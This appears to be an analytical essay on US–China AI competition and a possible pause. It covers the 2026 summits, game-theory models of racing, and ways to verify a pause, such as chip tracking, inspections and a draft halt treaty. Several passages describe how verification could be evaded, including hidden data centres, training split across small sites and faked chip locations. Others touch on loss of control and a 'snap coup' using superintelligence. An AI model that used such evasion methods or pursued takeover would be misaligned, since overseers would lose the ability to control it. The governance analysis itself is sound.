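Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that they expected to meet again in Miami in December. In September the two governments discussed AI within their trade negotiations for the first time, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). They had held separate talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but reached no agreement.

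During Xi's state visit to Washington later in September, the two sides agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Their accounts differ slightly. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The Americans called the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese called it AI, though the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A pause on superintelligence in the ordinary sense would need far more precise wording.

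Chinese expectations for the November round were fairly concrete. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved and listed what the two sides might discuss:

- how to classify risks, including what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control;
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens if it doesn't;
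- how to bring AI into the wider relationship, with full Chinese participation and a voice for other countries.

It is unclear whether the promised round took place. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that there had been conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The same day, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Gilad Abiri's Caixin essay of 24 November, whose title translates as *What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next*, still described the round as scheduled for that month. By early December neither government appeared to have announced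 that it had happened or published any result. Under the looser American wording, Washington could count the technical talks as the promised round.

The incident channel has mostly not been put into practice. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Abiri calls the channel a good first step but says it helps only after something has gone wrong, and thinks the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

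The Shenzhen summit on 19 November produced broader promises. According to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026), Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent said the two sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had explained how this would work. Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

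Bessent stressed, as reassurance, that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". For that reason, the pledge is little help in predicting what China would do if the United States paused. Both armies presumably want human commanders in charge anyway, so the agreement is shallow in Downs and colleagues' terms. It also has no means of verification. The 2026 summits show that the two governments can talk about AI while competing over chips, but they do not yet show whether either would give up something it wanted.

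### A race without a finish line

In *AI Race*, a response to the 2023 open letter, Prasad and Welch argue that the United States has to compete even though nobody can win permanently. They contrast a marathon, where it doesn't matter who led at the halfway mark, with an "indefinite race", which has no end and in which a competitor can be in danger whenever it falls behind. Their example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which either side could respond to the other's new battleships but neither could safely stay weaker for long.

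They give two reasons why even a short Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous. First, if AI greatly raises growth, the country that gets it first could keep pulling further ahead, and the Second World War suggests that the larger economy usually wins a long war. Second, leaders who think their country's position is about to get worse may decide to fight while they can. If China drew level during an American pause and expected the Americans to pull ahead again afterwards, Xi might see his best chance to seize Taiwan.

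The argument about timing matters, but it doesn't clearly favour racing. Prasad and Welch mention Japan, whose leaders attacked the United States in 1941 because they thought their position would only get worse. China would be in a similar position if it saw the United States moving permanently out of reach. By this reasoning, a growing American lead could be as dangerous as a temporary Chinese one, and a mutual pause, in which neither side expected to lose ground, might be safer than either. Prasad and Welch also make an exception if worries about AI's threat to human existence become overwhelming, and supporters of a pause say they already have.

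Arbel and Tokson also start from the premise that the race has no finish line, but conclude that it isn't worth running. If rivals soon copy each advance, a lead brings only temporary benefits. The only way to make it permanent would be to use it to conquer China or cripple its research, which might start a nuclear war. They think economic leads are fragile too, because customers switch easily between AI models. In their view, an American lead is worth having, but not if it means giving up safety rules like those that governments apply to medicines and cars.

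Their argument is weakest on AI that improves itself. They accept that a country with such AI could pull away, but only if the gains kept compounding. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and think competitors would catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. They wrote this in May 2026, and by September Amodei was saying that AI progress had sped up sharply because models were helping to build their successors. A lag of a few months matters more when models improve faster, so China's quick response to o1 may be a poor guide to how it would fare now.

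Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Arbel and Tokson argue that racing may create the contest it is meant to win. This bears directly on premise 2, but they offer it mostly as a theory and don't trace any particular Chinese decision to an American one. The quick appearance of R1 after o1 shows that a Chinese company copied an American advance, but it doesn't show that the company would have held back if the Americans had.

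### A deal that doesn't fix China in second place

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein assume that China will carry on unless it gets a reason not to. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) they argue that it will never accept a pacing agreement that puts it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's progress in AI, to get a deal that slows both sides. Chip controls are the most obvious way to throttle China's progress.

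History partly supports the view that China would reject a pause that left it behind the United States. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan left the treaty system in the 1930s after failing to win equality, but it had accepted the lower limit for more than a decade. China signed the nuclear test ban after carrying out far fewer tests than the United States, and has not openly tested since. However, a smaller nuclear arsenal could still deter an attack. If China's leaders believe that second place in AI would leave them defenceless, they have much less reason to accept it.

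The threat of throttling works only if China expects relief in return for slowing down. The United States would find that hard to promise, because it already restricts chips and many American officials want to keep the restrictions whatever China does. The threat is also weaker if China is learning to do without Nvidia, though Bessent's estimate that Chinese chips are many years behind suggests that it would still hurt for some time.

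Salib and Goldstein differ from Amodei, who prefers a slowdown that does not depend on a Chinese promise. His approach avoids the risk that China would cheat, but it gives China little reason to stop trying to catch up. Under Salib and Goldstein's approach, the United States would give up part of its advantage in exchange for Chinese restraint, so the trade is worth making only if that restraint can be verified.

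### What would show that China is responding to America

Premise 1, as it stands today, is true. Chinese companies are improving their models and no known order from Beijing tells them to stop. The evidence on premise 2 is much thinner, because the United States has never paused. A few observations would help to decide it:

| What to watch | Sign that China depends on America | Sign that it doesn't |
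|---|---|---|
| Chinese models after a long American delay | They draw level, then slow down | They move ahead at the old speed |
| New methods | They appear in China months after an American release | Chinese laboratories regularly find them first |
| Chinese rules after a new American limit | Beijing adopts a similar limit on development | Beijing leaves development alone, or speeds it up |
| Spending on chips and data centres | Plans shrink when American plans do | Plans stay on course |
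| The incident channel | China reports a serious failure of its own | It stays silent about failures that later come out |

The first two rows are about ability and the next two are mostly about intention. The answers could differ, as Chinese developers might slow down because they had nobody to copy, even while their government urged them on. The last row is about candour. A government that reported an embarrassing failure would give its rival information at some disadvantage to itself, which would be better evidence of good faith than another statement about human control.

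The delays that American companies have announced so far are too short to show how China would respond to a pause. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run is well within the normal variation between releases, and its American competitors are carrying on. A legal waiting period for all the main American developers would be a better experiment, especially if Washington told Beijing in advance what it would do if China paused too. Gorbachev tried something similar with nuclear tests in 1985 and knew within months that the United States would not join him. It would take longer to learn how China had responded, because a new training run is much harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear explosion.

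## When racing is rational and when pausing is

The United States and China would each have to decide whether to pause without knowing how the other would respond. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions like this, where the best choice depends on what someone else chooses. It helps show which beliefs about AI make racing the better choice and how strongly a government would have to hold them, though it can't predict what China would do.

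### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND research institute, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In it, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both stay silent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the payoffs below to show how supporters of racing see AI. Each cell gives our payoff first and the rival's second.

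| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| We race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing gets us a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had paused. A promise to pause doesn't change this, because each side would still gain by breaking it.

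In the stag hunt, or trust game, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. With invented numbers, the AI version looks like this:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| We race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is still the best response to a rival that races. But if the rival pauses, we get 3 by pausing and only 2 by racing. The game therefore has two stable outcomes: both sides pause, or both race. In either case, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Both sides prefer pausing together, so the only reason to race is doubt about what the other will do.

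The race argument against a mutual pause works only if the payoffs are those in the first table, the prisoner's dilemma. There, the rival has a reason to break its promise even if it is sure we will keep ours, whereas in a stag hunt it has a reason only if it doubts that we will. The argument against a unilateral pause is stronger, because pausing alone gets us 0 in both games.

The two games differ in whether racing alone has a higher payoff than pausing together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because of the catastrophes it could cause, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because coming first may not bring domination. Racing alone then has the same payoff as pausing together, which puts the game on the border between the two tables. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but with these payoffs it is still never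 worse than pausing, and it is better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. To support pausing, they need either a slightly lower payoff for racing alone or their separate argument that pausing makes the rival less likely to race.

### Why close competitors take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the earliest of the main models, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the others.

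Their formulas give these chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As expected, more competitors and more hostility make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, information can too. A team that knows it is barely ahead cuts its precautions to stay there, but without any information it can't tell whether cutting them would help. This seems to count against letting rivals inspect each other's laboratories.

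The result depends partly on the assumption that the best score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect who wins. They call a race more decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve the chance of winning. When rivals know each other's capabilities, they take more risks if they are close and fewer if they are far apart. In the paper's main example, this openness makes disaster less likely than secrecy does, unless the race is so decisive that a lead of 0.1 gives at least about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

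The four historical examples are less convincing than the mathematics. There is one for each combination of an open or secret race and rivals who are close or far apart, which is enough to illustrate the model but not to test it. The missile race and the space race of the late 1950s also fall into opposite categories, although the same two countries ran both at the same time with much the same rockets.

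In both models, a state never considers disaster worse than a rival's victory. At full enmity, it considers them equally bad. Anyone who thinks uncontrolled AI could kill everybody will find that this assumption makes racing seem far more rational than it is.

### When the risk outweighs the prize

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, drop that assumption. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets artificial general intelligence first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

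(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a stag hunt when the inequality is reversed. The left side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the winner's advantage. Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating alone then gains a country 2.4, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the danger costs it less than 2.4 and a stag hunt if it costs more.

A second version is played in rounds, and both countries earn something from their progress so far in each round until AI arrives. Suppose that *c* is 1, so that the prize is worth 1.4 more than the danger. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable only if a country earns at least 0.16 more per round by going slowly than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 1.4 more. Both conditions are demanding, because a country that accelerates alone would normally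 expect to earn more before AI arrives.

Restraint is easier to sustain if each country can threaten to race forever after the other cheats. While AI is still distant, this threat is enough if both countries are better off when both go slowly than when both accelerate. But with or without the threat, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AI gets closer, which is also when most people would want it. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate along the way, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

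### How bad losing control has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models the choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Two states choose once, at the same time, and five quantities determine the result:

- **Δ, the capability gap**, is the leader's head start. At 0 the two states are level.
- ***W*, the winner's advantage**, runs from 0, if coming second is as good as coming first, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
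- ***C*, the cost of losing control**, is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both states. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*.
- ***σ*, the uncertainty**, is how much luck affects who wins. It is the inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness.
- ***s*, the safety level**, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control.

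The 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys. In one survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

A state that races while its rival pauses gains a head start of 1 − *s*. Dividing this by the uncertainty gives the boost from racing, *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. Let *L* be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, which is 0.5 when they are level. The appendix derives two thresholds for each state. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

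*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × *L* − 1

If its rival races, it should still pause when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (eᴮ − 1) × *L* − 1

If two states are level, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the boost *B* is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, so 1 − e⁻ᴮ is 0.777 and eᴮ − 1 is 3.48. The first threshold is (1/0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. The second is (0.85/0.15) × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9.

Below 1.6, both states race, whatever each expects the other to do. Racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, which is worth the risk. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to do what the other does, so mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. Above 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races.

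Raising *C* from 1 to 5 changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. Pausing together is worth 0.50 in both games, but the value of racing alone falls from 0.57 to 0.08.

Changing the assumptions moves the thresholds a long way:

| Level states with | Only racing is stable | Both are stable | Only pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
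| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

Pausing is more attractive when luck matters more, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race.

A clear lead can make a mutual pause easier, though it can also tempt the laggard to cheat. With *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. Both race if *C* is below about 1.4. Between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it would still have a 62 per cent chance of winning if the laggard raced. The laggard races because this is its only real chance to overtake. Above about 3.6, both pause without having to trust each other, whereas level states would need a *C* of 8.9 to do so.

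*Safety Not Guaranteed* is less pessimistic about laggards. It concludes that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that a wider gap between leader and laggard makes the race safer when the rivals are mildly hostile, but more dangerous when they are very hostile.

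In the middle range, where both outcomes are stable, a government doesn't need to be certain that its rival will pause. If two level states have *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the payoffs imply that a government should pause when it is at least 79 per cent confident that its rival will too if *C* is 2, but only 20 per cent confident if *C* is 5. Verification can provide that confidence, and it needs to provide less when a government is more afraid of losing control.

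### What the thresholds depend on

The most questionable assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is that a pause still produces a winner. In the paper's model, if both states pause, each has an even chance of building superintelligence first, and the winner builds it with no risk. That describes a careful race better than a halt. The assumption also means that a state that pauses while an evenly matched rival races still wins 18 per cent of the time.

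Suppose instead that a state that pauses builds nothing, so a lone racer is sure to win, and that a mutual pause is still worth 0.5. The lower threshold rises from 1.6 to about 2.3, and the upper one disappears. Pausing is never best against a rival that is certain to race, however bad losing control would be, because the rival's AI carries the same 15 per cent risk whether or not we compete with it. At *C* = 5, the confidence we need that the rival will pause rises from 20 to about 52 per cent. The case for a mutual pause survives, but the case for pausing against a determined rival depends on a state that pauses still having a chance of winning.

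Pausing might be more attractive if the model counted the danger that a second racer adds. The model includes only the winner's safety, but a losing project could also cause a disaster, and a close competitor might make the winner more careless. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take even fewer precautions when the loser's choices also affect the danger, since each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. That makes mutual racing worse, so each side has more to gain from a mutual pause.

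Other simplifications matter too:

- **One move.** Neither state can respond if the other cheats, so the model has no response window. A chance to resume in time would make cheating less profitable. *Agreements Have a Clock* follows a pause over time instead.
- **Two players.** A third country could stay outside the pause. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually raises the danger.
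- **A shared *C*.** Suppose that two level states have *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, but one puts the cost at 5 and the other at 1. The second races whatever happens, and the first then races too. One unconvinced government is enough to prevent a pause.
- **Perfectly safe pauses.** If the winner after a mutual pause still had a 5 per cent chance of losing control, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2.0.
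- **No cost of delay.** A mutual pause is worth the same however long it lasts, although waiting for new medicines would cost lives.

The model also has no option between racing and pausing. The paper suggests adding the option of developing AI with more attention to safety, which it says might be the best choice in a narrow range of conditions. The pacing that Amodei and others propose is close to this option, so the thresholds above don't directly apply to it.

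### How much it is worth to come first

Supporters of racing think that *W* is close to 1. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that being months behind on AI "could mean being permanently left behind" (quoted in the online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*). He expected any treaty to be unstable in a tight race, because breakout would be easy and too tempting. In the model's terms, he assumes a large *W*, a small gap and little luck, the conditions that most favour racing. Separately, easy breakout makes it harder for either side to be confident that the other has paused.

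Winning could also end the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a state with a decisive advantage could use superintelligence to stop all other AI programmes by force. This would make its position permanent and justify a very high *W*. But the paper adds that whoever controlled the superintelligence could carry out a "snap coup" against their own government. The winning country's citizens might therefore gain much less than the people in charge of the AI, so it is unclear whose *W* belongs in the formula.

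Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think domination might require a lead of several generations of AI. They also cite other researchers' argument that military strength depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones. Software can't manufacture these by itself, and progress in robotics has been fairly slow. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, might create the necessary lead. But it would also make a government more likely to lose control of its AI, and then it couldn't use that lead.

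The claim that the winner of an AI race would gain total victory is hardest to defend when the loser has nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues review fears that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would let the winner threaten a nuclear power without fear of retaliation. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence devised them. If Fearon is right, a country with a secure nuclear arsenal could survive coming second, much as opponents of the hydrogen bomb thought atomic bombs would protect the United States.

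Even a false belief that AI could defeat nuclear forces would be dangerous, because a government that expected to lose its arsenal might fire first in a crisis. Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this kind of danger to argue against racing. They accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states want above all to survive. On those assumptions, a state has good reason to race, but its rival has good reason to attack before the race ends. They conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, like the stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

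In the formulas, *W* and the danger of racing are independent, so a higher *W* always favours racing. But by Katzke and Futerman's argument, a larger prize would also bring a greater risk of war, and at some point the added risk could outweigh the added gain. Their assumptions leave open questions that affect whether it would, such as whether the rival would notice in time and whether it would dare to attack a nuclear power. The Soviet Union didn't attack the United States to stop the hydrogen bomb, but few people at the time thought that the bomb would let its owner rule the world for good.

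### How dangerous it is to race

The disagreement over premise 4 involves two separate questions, how likely a loss of control is and how bad it would be. Someone can think extinction would be infinitely worse than Chinese domination and still favour racing if they think extinction is very unlikely.

The thresholds are very sensitive to that chance. In the main example, if racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15 but gave the same head start, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 6.8. The model uses a single number for both the risk and the head start, so in the model a 5 per cent risk also means a smaller head start, and the threshold rises only to 2.9. But a developer might find a way to move much faster at little extra risk, or might take large risks and gain very little speed.

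Supporters of racing also argue, much as Amodei did about the 2023 letter, that slowing down wouldn't improve safety much, because safety researchers need advanced AI to study and perhaps to help with their work. If so, a state that pauses comes nowhere near *s* = 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a race leaves less time to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also do little good if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. Their reply is a better argument for going slowly than for stopping, since a complete halt would give researchers time but no new models to study.

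Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, argues that deterrence cannot work for superintelligence as it does for nuclear weapons. A state can build a bomb without using it, but if AI is as dangerous as its critics say, building it and using it are the same act. A state that did not build it would have nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that neither side can rationally stop unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent.

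*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* answers Ash with a simple model in which nobody wins if both sides pause. The game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of doom exceeds 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is how many times worse doom is than winning is good. Ash's threshold of 50 per cent is right only if *r* is 1. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if *r* is 9, and to 1 per cent if *r* is 99. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 per cent or more.

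As the essay points out, this threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, so Ash's fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does make it harder to get both sides to pause. Suppose the chance of doom is 15 per cent and doom is 20 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should pause when it is at least 28 per cent confident that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be at least 54 per cent confident. Ash is therefore wrong that no agreement is possible, but right that the fear of losing makes an agreement more fragile.

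Nobody can measure *C*. A government that thinks foreign domination would be almost as bad as extinction has a *C* close to 0 when *W* is 1, and should race. One that thinks extinction is worse than domination by ten times the gap between winning and losing has a *C* well within the range where a mutual pause is stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that *C* is rising in practice, because experts have signed warnings, governments have set up safety institutes, and 61 per cent of Americans polled in 2023 said AI threatened humanity. This is good evidence that people are worried, but it doesn't show how they would weigh that worry against losing to China, which we would need to know to estimate *C*.

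### Changing the game

Governments can try to change the payoffs as well as estimate them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens, for example by developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. In the model this would lower *W*, because coming second would do less harm. It would also make a pause safer, though that isn't the strategy's aim.

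Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues proposed a harsher method in 2025, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. A state that raced alone would then be less likely to succeed, which could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without any treaty. But both governments would have to understand the threat and believe it. Better algorithms might eventually let a state do without the large data centres that make easy targets. And if cyberattacks stopped working against well-defended projects, missiles would be the only way left to carry out the threat.

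Premise 2, that our pausing will not change what the rival does, is harder to find in the formulas. The states choose at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's choice. But each acts on what it expects the other to do, and our behaviour can change what a rival expects of us. In a stag hunt, that change could be enough to move both sides from racing to pausing, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could be right that restraint makes a rival less likely to race. In a prisoner's dilemma with a single move, it would make no difference, because the rival does better by racing whatever it expects. American restraint could therefore reassure a Chinese government that already feared losing control of AI, but a government without that fear would see it as a chance to get ahead.

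## How an AI pause could be checked and how long it would last

In a stag hunt, a government pauses if it is confident enough that its rival will pause too. For nuclear tests, distant seismic stations supply much of that confidence. A training run gives off no such distinctive signal. It produces heat for weeks or months, but so does a data centre that is only answering customers' questions. From outside, the two are about as hard to tell apart as a germ weapons plant and a vaccine factory. But frontier AI requires thousands of specialised chips, and very few factories can make them.

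### What inspectors would have to watch

| What to watch | What makes it easier to see | What makes it harder to see |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds | Companies have already sold many, and smugglers can move them |
| Data centres | Large ones draw a lot of power and often appear in public reports | Small ones look like any other building |
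| Large training runs | They occupy thousands of chips for a long time | They look like ordinary computing, and developers may be able to split them among many sites |
| Research | Leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff | A new idea needs no special building or equipment |

Larger data centres are easier to detect. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips is hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find 1,000 chips, and finding fewer than 100 might be very difficult. Smaller nuclear tests are also harder to detect, but a country can't combine a hundred tiny explosions to get the results of a large one. With AI, many small sites may become able to do the work of a large one, because developers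 are getting better at training one model across many sites.

### The methods and how ready they are

For this reason Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres. They assume that the cheat is a government with plenty of money and skill. To check that nobody is carrying out a large training run, inspectors would go through roughly these steps:

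1. **Locate the chips.** Inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Alternatively, each chip could prove its own location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay shows roughly how far away it is. But the chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake its location.
2. **Set aside computers that could not take part in a large run.** Inspectors would exclude ordinary chips and perhaps very small groups of AI chips.
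3. **Check what the remaining chips are doing.** Each operator keeps a record of its work, and inspectors rerun samples to see whether they get the same results. If the confirmed work accounts for nearly all the available chip time, too little is left for a secret training run.

The third step is the hardest. Neither government would let its rival copy a secret model. The reruns would therefore have to happen in a data centre that both trusted not to leak, and nobody has built one.

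Some checks don't require inspectors to look at the work at all. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions need to send very little. Inspectors could therefore let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. Another option is a tamper-proof processor attached to each chip to monitor its activity. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

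A treaty might also require tests of finished models. Inspectors would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use, and secure chips could help them do that. But researchers still don't know how to test for many of the properties that matter.

When the survey came out, most of the methods it covered needed years of further development. Scher and Thiergart are still hopeful, because inspectors with enough access can do without much of the missing technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes the same case more confidently. It proposes that inspectors work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, and argues that a training run there could hardly be hidden from them. That is persuasive for known data centres, but a government that wanted to cheat would use one that inspectors didn't know about.

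The verification methods that could start soonest are also the most intrusive. A foreign inspector who walks around a data centre and questions engineers may learn a good deal about how its owner builds models. Coe and Vaynman blame this kind of exposure for the rarity of arms control. Better technology would matter mainly because it could reduce what inspectors learn, which might make governments more willing to admit them.

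### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear inspections raised similar worries about secrecy, so American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles under soft covers that hid the design. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable obstacles to monitoring AI chips would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. He estimates that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones, or less.

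Baker finds no known major failures by the strongest systems for verifying nuclear non-proliferation, limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and nuclear test bans. But few governments have seriously tried to cheat these systems. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme under the stricter inspections introduced after Iraq's secret programme was discovered, and inspectors detected some of Iran's undeclared work.

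The earlier system missed secret facilities in four countries, and Iraq ran part of its programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Negotiators had apparently assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret plants, or that most countries could not build them. An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres would repeat this mistake. But the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, so Baker recommends starting early with an incomplete system that governments can easily expand.

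Nuclear inspections, however, can be slow. For 2021, inspectors had not finished deciding whether 60 of the 132 countries under the stricter rules were free of undeclared nuclear activity. Such delays may be tolerable when a bomb takes years to build, but they would be too long if a rival could gain a decisive lead in AI within months.

### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has written the most detailed proposal for a halt. Its draft treaty limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations involved, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it:

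- **Above 10²⁴ operations:** banned. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as many.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** allowed only if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve, and only with methods on an agreed list.
- **Below 10²²:** unrestricted.

A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of existing models. People could keep using today's models, and applications such as medical AI and self-driving cars could get exemptions.

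Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

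The draft also bans research on more efficient training of general-purpose models and on better AI chips, because better methods reduce the computing power needed to train an equally capable model. On past trends, that requirement falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it legally, without inspectors. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

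The ban on research is the weakest part of the scheme. Inspectors can count chips, but a handful of people could develop a new method on ordinary computers, and MIRI admits that such small efforts would be hard to detect. The line between banned and permitted research is also vague. Officials would have to decide whether a project "materially advances" towards superintelligence, and similar wording caused years of argument about virus research.

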